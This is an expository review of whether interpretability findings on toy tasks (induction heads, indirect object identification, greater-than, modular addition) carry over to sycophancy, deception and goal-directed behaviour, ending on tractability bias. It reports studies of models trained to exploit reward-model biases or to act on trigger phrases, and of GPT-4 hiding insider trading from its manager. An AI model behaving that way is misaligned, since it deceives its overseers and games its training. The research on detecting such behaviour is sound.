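# Do mechanisms found on canonical toy tasks generalize to safety-relevant model behaviour?

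## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Researchers in the field work mostly on language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training process but do not write the procedures that the trained model follows, so researchers have to reconstruct them afterwards, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

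The most detailed explanations in interpretability concern very simple tasks. In one of the best known, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has become a canonical task, meaning a simple task that many interpretability papers reuse as their standard case.

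Much of the interest in such work comes from the worry that an advanced model might deceive its users, flatter them or pursue goals that nobody gave it. The argument connecting the work to this worry goes roughly as follows. Researchers found the parts of a small model that carry out a simple task, and confirmed the finding by tampering with those parts. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have a similar design, so we should be able to learn something about deception in them from what researchers found in the small model.

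Wang and colleagues drew only a cautious version of this conclusion, writing that their result pointed to "opportunities" to extend such understanding to larger models and harder tasks. The bolder version depends on a condition described in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Insights from small models can transfer to large ones if the same internal structures form in different models and tasks. Otherwise, each model and task will need a good deal of separate work.

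### How a transformer completes a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, of which GPT-2 small has 12. Each layer computes something from the numbers it receives and adds the result to them. The running sum at each position in the text is the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update in each layer is:

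new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Layers only add to a token's original numbers, so the final sum is those numbers plus every component's contribution. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one component contributed.

The attention output comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the tokens up to that point and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. At the final word "to" in the example sentence, certain heads in late layers put much of their weight on "Mary" and copy that name to the final position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time, transforming the information already there and often retrieving stored facts.

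After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The next token is either the one with the top score or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It is added to the text, and the process repeats. For IOI, researchers usually record the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

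A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some concept, such as "Texas" or "a request for something harmful". A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features as directions in activation space. They treat the activations h as approximately a weighted sum of these directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a direction and each α is the strength of that concept on the current input. A probe is a classifier that detects a concept from the activations. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change the output.

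### Circuits, and how researchers test them

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. The evidence for a circuit comes mainly from interventions. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the Mary-and-John sentence and records the score gap. The researcher then runs it on a sentence with the same grammar and three unrelated names, say "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", and saves the output of one head. Finally the researcher repeats the first run with the saved output in place of that head's own. The fall in the gap measures what the head contributed:

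effect of a component = score on the normal run − score with the component's output replaced

Ablation removes a component's output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set the output to zero, perhaps because later components rely on a typical level of input. They instead replaced it with the component's average output over many three-name sentences, which removes information about which names appeared but keeps information about the grammar.

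To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour on the tested inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically account for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also requires a circuit to stay much the same across inputs and to differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks, since a set of components that appears in every task's circuit explains little about any particular task.

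Attribution graphs are a newer kind of circuit diagram, built from features rather than the whole heads used in the IOI work. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of features that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning. For one prompt and one output token, they then calculate how strongly each active feature increased or decreased each later feature and the output. The graph's nodes are features, input tokens, candidate outputs and error terms for whatever the substitute misses, and its edges are the direct influences between them. Pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

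A companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Tests like this matter because the graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from the model itself. The researchers got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

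The original graphs also treat the attention weights as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. That would be a serious gap for the Mary-and-John sentence, because the choice between the names happens largely in the attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to cover attention weights.

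### Three kinds of simplified case

Researchers simplify in different places, and the place matters for what they can conclude.

A toy model is a very small network trained only on a simple task. The standard task is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned to do this with a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Nobody had anticipated this solution, and researchers worked it out only afterwards. Because such a network does nothing else, its mechanism doesn't have to share components with other tasks.

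IOI in GPT-2 small is a narrow task posed to a general language model. The model learned from ordinary text, and the researcher simplifies the problem by choosing the inputs. The mechanism that handles the names shares its heads and layers with everything else the model does. Narrow tasks can also be posed to larger models, as the Dallas prompt shows.

A planted-behaviour model is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to behave in some unwanted or odd way so that they can study the result. AI papers often call these "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. One that Lindsey and colleagues examined had learned to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training. For example, it recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. The network is realistic and the behaviour can be fairly elaborate, but the way the behaviour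 got there is artificial. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether a model trained to misbehave on seeing a trigger phrase is deceiving anyone, or only executing a conditioned reflex.

### Sycophancy, deception and goal-directed behaviour

A popular definition of sycophancy, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is a model's tendency to match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines part of this precisely enough for experiments. A model shows sycophantic agreement when it repeats a user's false claim despite answering a neutrally worded question correctly, which rules out ignorance as the explanation. The paper treats flattery of the user as a separate behaviour.

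Others think this is too narrow. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy by three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the response moves towards that cue, and independent judgement is lost as a result. The response does not have to contain a factual error. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five main ways of measuring sycophancy and observed that researchers had not checked any of them against how people perceive the responses.

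Definitions of deception differ on whether it requires intent. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does not require it, and counts any signal that leads a receiver into false beliefs and benefits the system. Smith and colleagues focus more narrowly on strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They compare a stick insect, whose body misleads predators whatever it does; a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden; and a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Only the poker player deceives strategically. To distinguish the dog from the player, an observer has to know how each would act if the other party believed something different.

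The narrower sense is the useful one for research on mechanisms. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit doing so. In a quarter of runs, it trades and conceals the trade. A test that looks only at behaviour will label those runs deceptive, even though the system has no mechanism of deception to find. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), real deception requires, among other things, that the deceiver privately keep an accurate representation of the facts.

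Goal-directed behaviour is even harder to define. MacDermott and colleagues call a system goal-directed to the extent that its choices are well predicted by assuming it maximises some measure of success. By this definition, a mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze is goal-directed, unlike one that wanders at random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such definitions confuse motivation with ability, and measures how far a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that behaviour does not settle whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists. That may be too strong, since a description can be useful for prediction without being the only one, but their argument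 does mean that a claim to have located "the goal" inside a model depends on how finely someone has specified the goal.

IOI has a very different form from these. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes it as convenient because the right answer is one token, success is easy to score, and the prompts vary along controlled dimensions. A flattering review of someone's poem has no single correct or incorrect token, since it could be worded in thousands of ways. Even a one-word answer needs careful interpretation because, as Shkolnikov points out, random sampling can produce a falsehood when the model's scores favoured the truth.

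Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens poses a further difficulty. Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model chose one specific token, and Barez and colleagues regard longer behaviour as an open challenge. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and later hid this from its manager, so the deception lies in the relation between two separate acts. Goals also show over a series of actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a model finding its way across a grid and scored whole routes.

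Unlike IOI, the safety-relevant behaviours also depend on context. "You're right" is sycophantic or sincere depending on whether the user is right and on what the model would otherwise have said. This affects how experiments can be run. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and averaged a head's output only over sentences from the same template, so that each position kept the same grammatical role. Ordinary conversations don't share a structure like this. Researchers can fit sycophancy into similar templates, for instance with short factual questions, which makes the experiments cleaner, but they then have to show that the result still applies to the review of the poem.

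### Four things that might carry over

"Generalise" can mean several things here, and the evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The most specific thing that could generalize is a component, such as head 9.9 in GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), which copies names to the end of the sentence. We can ask whether this head does a similar job in other tasks that GPT-2 small performs. A different model has its own weights, so it could at most contain a head with the same function.

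An algorithm is more abstract. In outline, the IOI circuit finds the names, suppresses the repeated one and outputs the one that remains, and another model could follow the same steps with different heads. Barez and colleagues call convergence on shared algorithms weak universality, and find more support for it than for strong universality, in which internal representations also converge. For deception, the hope would be that some step recurs, perhaps suppressing one candidate answer so that the model outputs another. That is still a conjecture, which the IOI result does not establish.

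General principles might carry over even if no algorithm does. The main example is the idea that models store concepts as directions in activation space. If this held for honesty or for a user's opinions, probes and steering could work on a frontier model even if nobody had mapped its circuits. Barez and colleagues consider the principle a useful approximation in some settings, but with too many counterexamples to be a law.

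Finally, the research methods have already been applied to safety-relevant behaviour. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses patching to find attention heads that matter when reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, commit to deception. In four models, the selected heads made up between 0.8% and 8.3% of the total. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) built attribution graphs for deceptive outputs of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Neither result depends on the models containing any part of GPT-2's name circuit. But patching needs a pair of contrasting inputs and a score to compare, both of which the grammar of the sentence supplies in IOI. To study deception, researchers must first decide which outputs are deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples that they can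 label with confidence.

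## What was found on the canonical tasks

Interpretability papers often cite four results from 2021 to 2023. They concern induction heads, which continue repeated text; the indirect object identification (IOI) task; a "greater-than" task in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years; and modular addition in a toy model. In all four cases, researchers intervened on the network as well as observing it, so each result supports some causal claim. The scope of each claim depends on which inputs they tested and how much of the mechanism they could explain.

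### Induction heads

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. The one-layer models worked mostly like lookup tables. For particular tokens A, B and C, they made C more likely if A had appeared earlier and the current token was B. The two-layer models had learned a more general rule. When any token reappeared, they made the token that had followed it earlier more likely.

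One text they used was the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which mentions "Mrs Dursley" more than once. Suppose the model has read "Mrs Dursley" and the latest token is another "Mrs". "Dursley" is split into several tokens, starting with "D", so the model needs to find that "D" and repeat it.

To see how it does this, we need one more detail about attention. At every position, a head computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. How much attention position i pays to an earlier position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

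attention score (i, j) = query at i · key at j

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Here the query at the second "Mrs" has to match the key at "D", although the two tokens have nothing in common. Two heads in different layers get round this:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. At "D", it adds information about "Mrs" to the residual stream.
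2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from the residual stream, so the key at "D" now contains information about "Mrs". The query at the second "Mrs" matches it. The head attends to "D" and raises its score.

A one-layer model can't do this, because the second step needs the output of the first.

Elhage and colleagues checked the explanation on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, so they could not have been relying on which words usually go together. The researchers also found the predicted matching and copying operations in the weights. They later corrected a diagram that had been affected by a bug, and the new version shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit was therefore somewhat more complicated than they had first described. A larger omission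 is that the explanation does not cover MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then made a much bolder proposal in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th, where the loss is −ln(the probability the model gave to the token that came next).

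"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and measured how much better they predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference in loss rose sharply from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, which means giving the true next token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads, which predict that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text, formed in the same period. This rule can also lead to errors. After the change, the models were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

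Timing alone is weak evidence, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, because the models may have learned at that point to combine layers in general, producing both the induction heads and other sources of in-context learning. So they changed the architecture to let each key include some of the previous token's key, which makes induction possible even in a one-layer model. One-layer models, which otherwise improve little, then showed the same jump. They also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing these heads clearly reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered the evidence that the heads accounted for most of it only suggestive.

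"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its largest models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. It does give striking examples from them, such as an induction head that attended to the corresponding word in another language when the model was translating. But the paper defines an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens, and a head can pass that test without using the two steps above. The paper also reports signs that GPT-2 has a second method, which uses the positions of tokens.

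*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed the induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and tested them on synthetic sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse than before, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Because the sequences were synthetic, these results don't show how much of in-context learning on ordinary text depends on induction heads.

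### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found induction heads with a different function in GPT-2 small. They traced the circuit with path patching, a finer version of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component, whereas path patching changes it only for a chosen destination, such as the final scores or another head's queries, and holds the remaining heads at their original outputs. They first looked for heads that directly affected the final scores, then for heads that affected those heads, working back towards the names.

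In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit works as follows:

1. **Detecting the repeated name.** At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Two previous-token heads have already added information about "John" to the residual stream at "went", so four induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". Normally this would make "went" more likely. Here, later heads use the output as another signal that "John" is a repeat and of where it first appeared.
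2. **Suppressing it.** Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") operate at the final "to". They put about half their attention on the second "John" and copy the information collected there. This changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. **Copying the other name.** Three name-mover heads, also at "to", put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and raise its score.

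Wang and colleagues ran a separate test of whether the name movers copy names. They took the representation of a name early in the network, applied a name mover's weights to it, and converted the result into token scores. The same name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also worked out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It might be the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (the position of the first "John"). By patching in outputs from sentences where one or both of these were wrong, they found that the gap between the two names' scores was approximately

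gap ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each term is 1 when the information is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and the name term is 0 when the information is about an unrelated name. With both reversed, the measured gap was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary". The intervention showed that position matters more than twice as much as the name, which is not obvious from the task and can't be learned from the output alone.

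Two other heads, called negative name movers, attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculated that this limits the penalty in training when the model is confidently wrong. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as backup name movers, though the cut-off was arbitrary and only four of the eight closely resembled the originals. They suspected that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not establish the cause.

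That brings the total to 26 heads. It also means that ablating a component may show how the network compensates for the loss but reveal little about what the component normally does.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three tests. F is the average score gap, M is the whole model, and C is the circuit alone. C∖K is the circuit without a set of heads K.

A circuit is faithful here if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's gap of 3.56. People often summarise this as the circuit recovering 87% of the performance.

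**Completeness** means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. If a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task, a circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful but incomplete. When that mechanism is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails but the model can still do the task. So |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of the circuit's components. There are too many sets to check them all. The differences were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original gap.

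The **minimality** criterion tests whether every head is needed. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v as well as K gives a noticeably different gap than removing K alone. For example, with two of the duplicate-token heads already removed, removing the third lowered the gap from 1.90 to 0.60. Every head passed, although some changed the gap by only about 1% of its original size.

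The completeness result is the most important of the three for anyone hoping to build on the circuit. A simpler circuit with half as many heads was off by only 0.1 on faithfulness, so a good faithfulness score is not enough to identify the right explanation. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness when tested with random sets of heads and whole classes of heads, but in the worst-case search both circuits failed about equally badly. The sets that search found mixed heads from different classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what was missing.

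They also explained only the attention heads. They left the MLPs in place, and when they removed all but the first, the gap fell to −1.1. They didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

Still, the explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", between the introduction of the two names and the gift. The model then scored "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers admitted that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

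### Names and objects that break the task

GPT-2 small sometimes fails at IOI even without such tricks. Its 99.3% success rate comes from a random sample of sentences. In a test of all of the roughly nine million sentences that one ordering of the names allows, the model scored the wrong name higher in 1.35% of them. These failures are concentrated in particular names. When Lisa gives something to Katie, the right name outscores the wrong one by an average of only 0.02, and the gap varies so much from sentence to sentence that the model is close to guessing. The average gap is also small, between 0.20 and 0.28, when Lisa is paired with Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay, compared with about 1.8 when she is paired with other names. GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large have overall failure rates of only 0.04% and 0.06%.

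For these pairs of names, GPT-2 small hardly performs the task that the circuit is supposed to explain. Wang and colleagues averaged over names, so we can't tell from their results whether the circuit fails for Lisa and Katie or something else overrides it.

The object can matter too. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* had GPT-2 small complete 300 IOI sentences and counted a success only if the first word it produced was the right name. The model succeeded 79.7% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with 99.3%, which only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one. On average the model gives the right name a probability of just 49%, so it can meet that requirement and still write something else. Most of the failures came from sentences with "the keys" as the object. The model failed on 42 of these 45 sentences, compared with 19 of the other 255.

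The paper also found a feature that was active almost exclusively on the "keys" sentences and that an automatic labelling tool had linked to cryptographic keys. Removing the feature did not help (accuracy on those sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%), which counts against the explanation that the wrong sense of the word was disrupting the task. The effect of the word itself was real, with failure rates between 75% and 93% across five random samples of sentences. Its cause remains unknown, and the description of the IOI circuit does not explain it because it does not cover objects.

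### Greater-than

GPT-2 small can also complete "The war lasted from the year 1789 to the year 17". The model reads 1789 as two tokens, "17" and "89", so a sensible next token is a number from 90 to 99. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, generated 10,000 sentences like this from one template, with 120 nouns and different starting years. They scored the model by

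Σ p(y) for y > 89 − Σ p(y) for y ≤ 89

where p(y) is the probability of each two-digit ending, and 89 changes with the starting year. The score runs from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%.

The researchers found the circuit by path patching, using the same sentence with "1701" in place of "1789". A component that normally favours endings above 89 then favours any ending above 01, so the model makes more mistakes. This identified seven attention heads and the last four MLPs (layers 8 to 11). The researchers converted each component's output directly into token scores to see what it contributed.

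At the final "17", the attention heads attend to "89" and copy it there, which gives the later layers the starting year but also raises the score of "89" itself, a wrong answer. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then raise the scores of the endings above 89. The MLP in layer 11 does the same, but mainly for roughly the first fifty years after the start, which may reflect how long wars and dynasties usually last. The MLP in layer 8 affects the output mostly through later MLPs. Patching its direct effect on the output reduced performance by 14%, while patching its effect through later MLPs reduced it by 39%.

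Hanna and colleagues then gave the real year only to the circuit and "01" to the rest of the model. The score was 72.7%, close to the original. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −36.6%, meaning the model put more probability on impossible years than on possible ones. On this template, the circuit is nearly sufficient, and the model can't do the task without it.

How the MLPs determine which numbers are larger is much less clear. In the layer 10 MLP, most of the 3,072 neurons hardly matter, and no single neuron compares the numbers, but the ten most important together compute a rough version of greater-than. The researchers also found that the model's representations of years lie in order along a curve. Removing the dimensions that contain the curve made little difference, even though this ordering seems well suited to comparing numbers. The MLPs may simply have memorised which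 endings follow each year.

Given a war that lasted "from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", where YY stands for two digits, the model should choose a smaller number, but it uses the same circuit and chooses a larger one. "Greater-than" is therefore a fair description of the circuit's output on the original template, but we shouldn't read it as a general understanding of size or dates.

### Modular addition in a toy model

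*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer does modular addition. The researchers trained the network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. It learned to represent the numbers as angles and addition as rotation.

A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is an angle of w = 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle:

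cos 270° = 0, sin 270° = −1
cos 150° ≈ −0.87, sin 150° = 0.5

To add the numbers it needs the sine and cosine of the combined angle. Two standard identities supply them:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These belong to an angle of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network still has to turn the angle into an answer, and it does so by giving every possible answer c the score

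cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For c = 2 this is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 1, the highest value a cosine can have. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1. This last step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each answer and can be stored in its weights. The attention heads and MLP compute the products in the two identities, which are harder.

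With 113 numbers on a single circle, adjacent answers would be hard to tell apart, because if the right one scores 1, the next scores 0.998. The network avoided this by using several circles. The angle for each step is w = 2πk/113, where k is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes round the circle. The network mainly used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the five cosines. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2. No wrong answer could reach 5, because all five cosines equal 1 only at the correct answer.

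The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A sum of these cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made performance much worse, while removing everything else from the output reduced the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.73). There were also only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so they could examine every one and would not miss a combination like Lisa and Katie.

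They used the explanation to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs, and its accuracy on the rest jumped after around 10,000 passes through the data. By tracking the five frequencies, they saw the rotation method develop gradually from about pass 1,400, while accuracy on new pairs was still low. The jump came later, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

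The simple formulas did not closely fit about 15% of the MLP's neurons, and the researchers could not predict when the jump would occur. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since offered an account of how such frequencies emerge from random starting weights in networks without attention. Different training settings can also lead networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums, according to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

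## Why research gathers on a few convenient cases

Two of the four results in the previous section come from GPT-2 small, and another comes from a network that can only add. Researchers wanted to find out whether anyone could explain a transformer's behaviour at all, so they sensibly started with the cases they had the best chance of explaining. But choosing cases this way limits what we can infer from the results about other behaviours.

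Tractability bias is the distortion caused by choosing cases because they are easy to study. Researchers pick cases that look manageable, so the harder ones go unexamined. They then report the results that came out clearly and say little about the rest. Publishing every failure would correct the selective reporting, but it would still leave out the cases that nobody tried.

### Rats, fruit flies and chess

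Biologists choose laboratory species largely for convenience. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in under two weeks, and a laboratory can keep thousands of them cheaply in bottles. Anyone who starts working on fruit flies today can also use techniques and mutant strains developed over the past century. Each laboratory that adopts a species adds to the tools available to the next, which makes the species more convenient to study.

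In a 1949 address called "The Snark was a Boojum", the psychologist Frank Beach complained about how narrow comparative psychology had become. The field was supposed to compare the behaviour of different species. Beach had reviewed the articles that a leading journal in the field published between 1911 and 1948, and Macrì and Richter (2015) summarise his findings in a review that borrows his title. The number of articles rose over the period while the number of species fell by about half, and by the late 1940s some 70% of articles concerned the Norway rat. About 80% of the studies dealt with learning, reflexes and simple reactions, or the senses, and very few with social, emotional or reproductive behaviour.

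The title comes from a Lewis Carroll poem in which a party hunts a creature called the Snark, and anyone whose Snark turns out to be a Boojum vanishes. Beach thought that psychologists had set out to find general laws of behaviour but ended up studying the white rat, and that comparative psychology had vanished as a result. His counts show how concentrated the field had become, but only studies of other animals could show whether the findings about rats were true of them too.

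Computer scientists have compared chess to the fruit fly since the mid-1960s, according to *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011). They meant it as praise, apparently because chess is familiar and fairly simple, yet studying it can still produce valid knowledge about more complex systems. The Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod made the comparison famous. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, later objected that competition and commerce had pushed the science aside, as if geneticists "had organized fruit fly races" and concentrated on breeding flies that could win them (quoted in Battles, 2010, *Chess Match (11)*).

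Beach objected to the choice of animal, whereas McCarthy accepted chess as a subject but thought that researchers had begun to treat success at chess as the goal.

### Why a few genes get most of the papers

It's hard to measure tractability bias without a list of the cases researchers could have chosen. The human genome provides such a list, of about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of genes to predict how many publications each gene had received. It used nothing about a gene's history or its role in disease. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. A model with just 15 of the features did almost as well (0.61). These include the length of the gene and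 how much of its protein occurs in HeLa cells, a standard laboratory cell line. Researchers had already suspected that all 15 affected how easy a gene was to study with traditional methods.

Research also concentrates on genes that were studied early. Those reported on by 1991 make up 16% of the total but account for 49% of the literature published in 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of publications on the corresponding genes in other species, the correlation rose to 0.87. So the choice of convenient animals also affects which human genes get attention.

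Some of this attention is deserved. The most-studied genes are three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as causing harm when they stop working, but they get about thirteen times as much attention.

A more recent analysis suggests that habit is only one cause. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample of those ranked below 10,000 in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*. The less-studied genes were typically about a quarter as active (5.5 against 21.1 on a standard scale). They also tended to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues, which may make them harder to study with the usual animals and methods.

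The genes biologists have neglected differ from the ones they have studied in ways that could affect how the genes work. This makes it harder to generalize from the studied genes than if biologists had neglected genes at random, which would have left a fair sample.

Bias in reporting is easiest to see in experiments that test nearly every gene at once, because the researchers don't have to choose their genes in advance. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) looked at 148 studies that measured changes in gene activity. Together, the studies found significant changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts named only 161.

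An abstract has room for only a few genes, so the small number is not surprising, but the researchers favoured well-known ones. The 18,295 genes had received about as much previous attention as human genes in general, whereas the 161 were much better known. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern when they picked one gene at random from each title and abstract, so a few papers with long lists did not cause it. Concern about citations doesn't seem to justify the preference. Since 2001, articles on less popular genes have tended to receive more citations, although Richardson's team found no significant difference for large-scale studies of this kind.

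### An invented literature of successes

A made-up example shows how the two effects differ. Suppose 10% of a language model's behaviours have a compact circuit (one small enough for a person to understand). Researchers pick 1,000 behaviours at random and look for a circuit behind each. Their tests detect 80% of the compact circuits and give a false positive for 5% of the behaviours without one.

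In a hypothetical set of 1,000 behaviours, 100 have a compact circuit. Of these, 80 pass a test for one, and so do 45 of the other 900. If researchers publish only their successes, the literature will consist of 125 papers, all reporting a compact circuit, and 45 of them (36%) will be wrong. A reader could easily conclude that nearly every behaviour has a compact circuit, when 90% have none.

Publishing the 875 failures would solve most of this. Readers would see that the success rate was 12.5%, and anyone who knew the error rates of the tests could work out the true share:

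true share = (success rate − false-pass rate) / (catch rate − false-pass rate) = (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10

Now suppose researchers pick 1,000 behaviours because they look easy, and half of these have a compact circuit. The share in the whole population is still 10%.

| | Picked at random | Picked because they look easy |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours studied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
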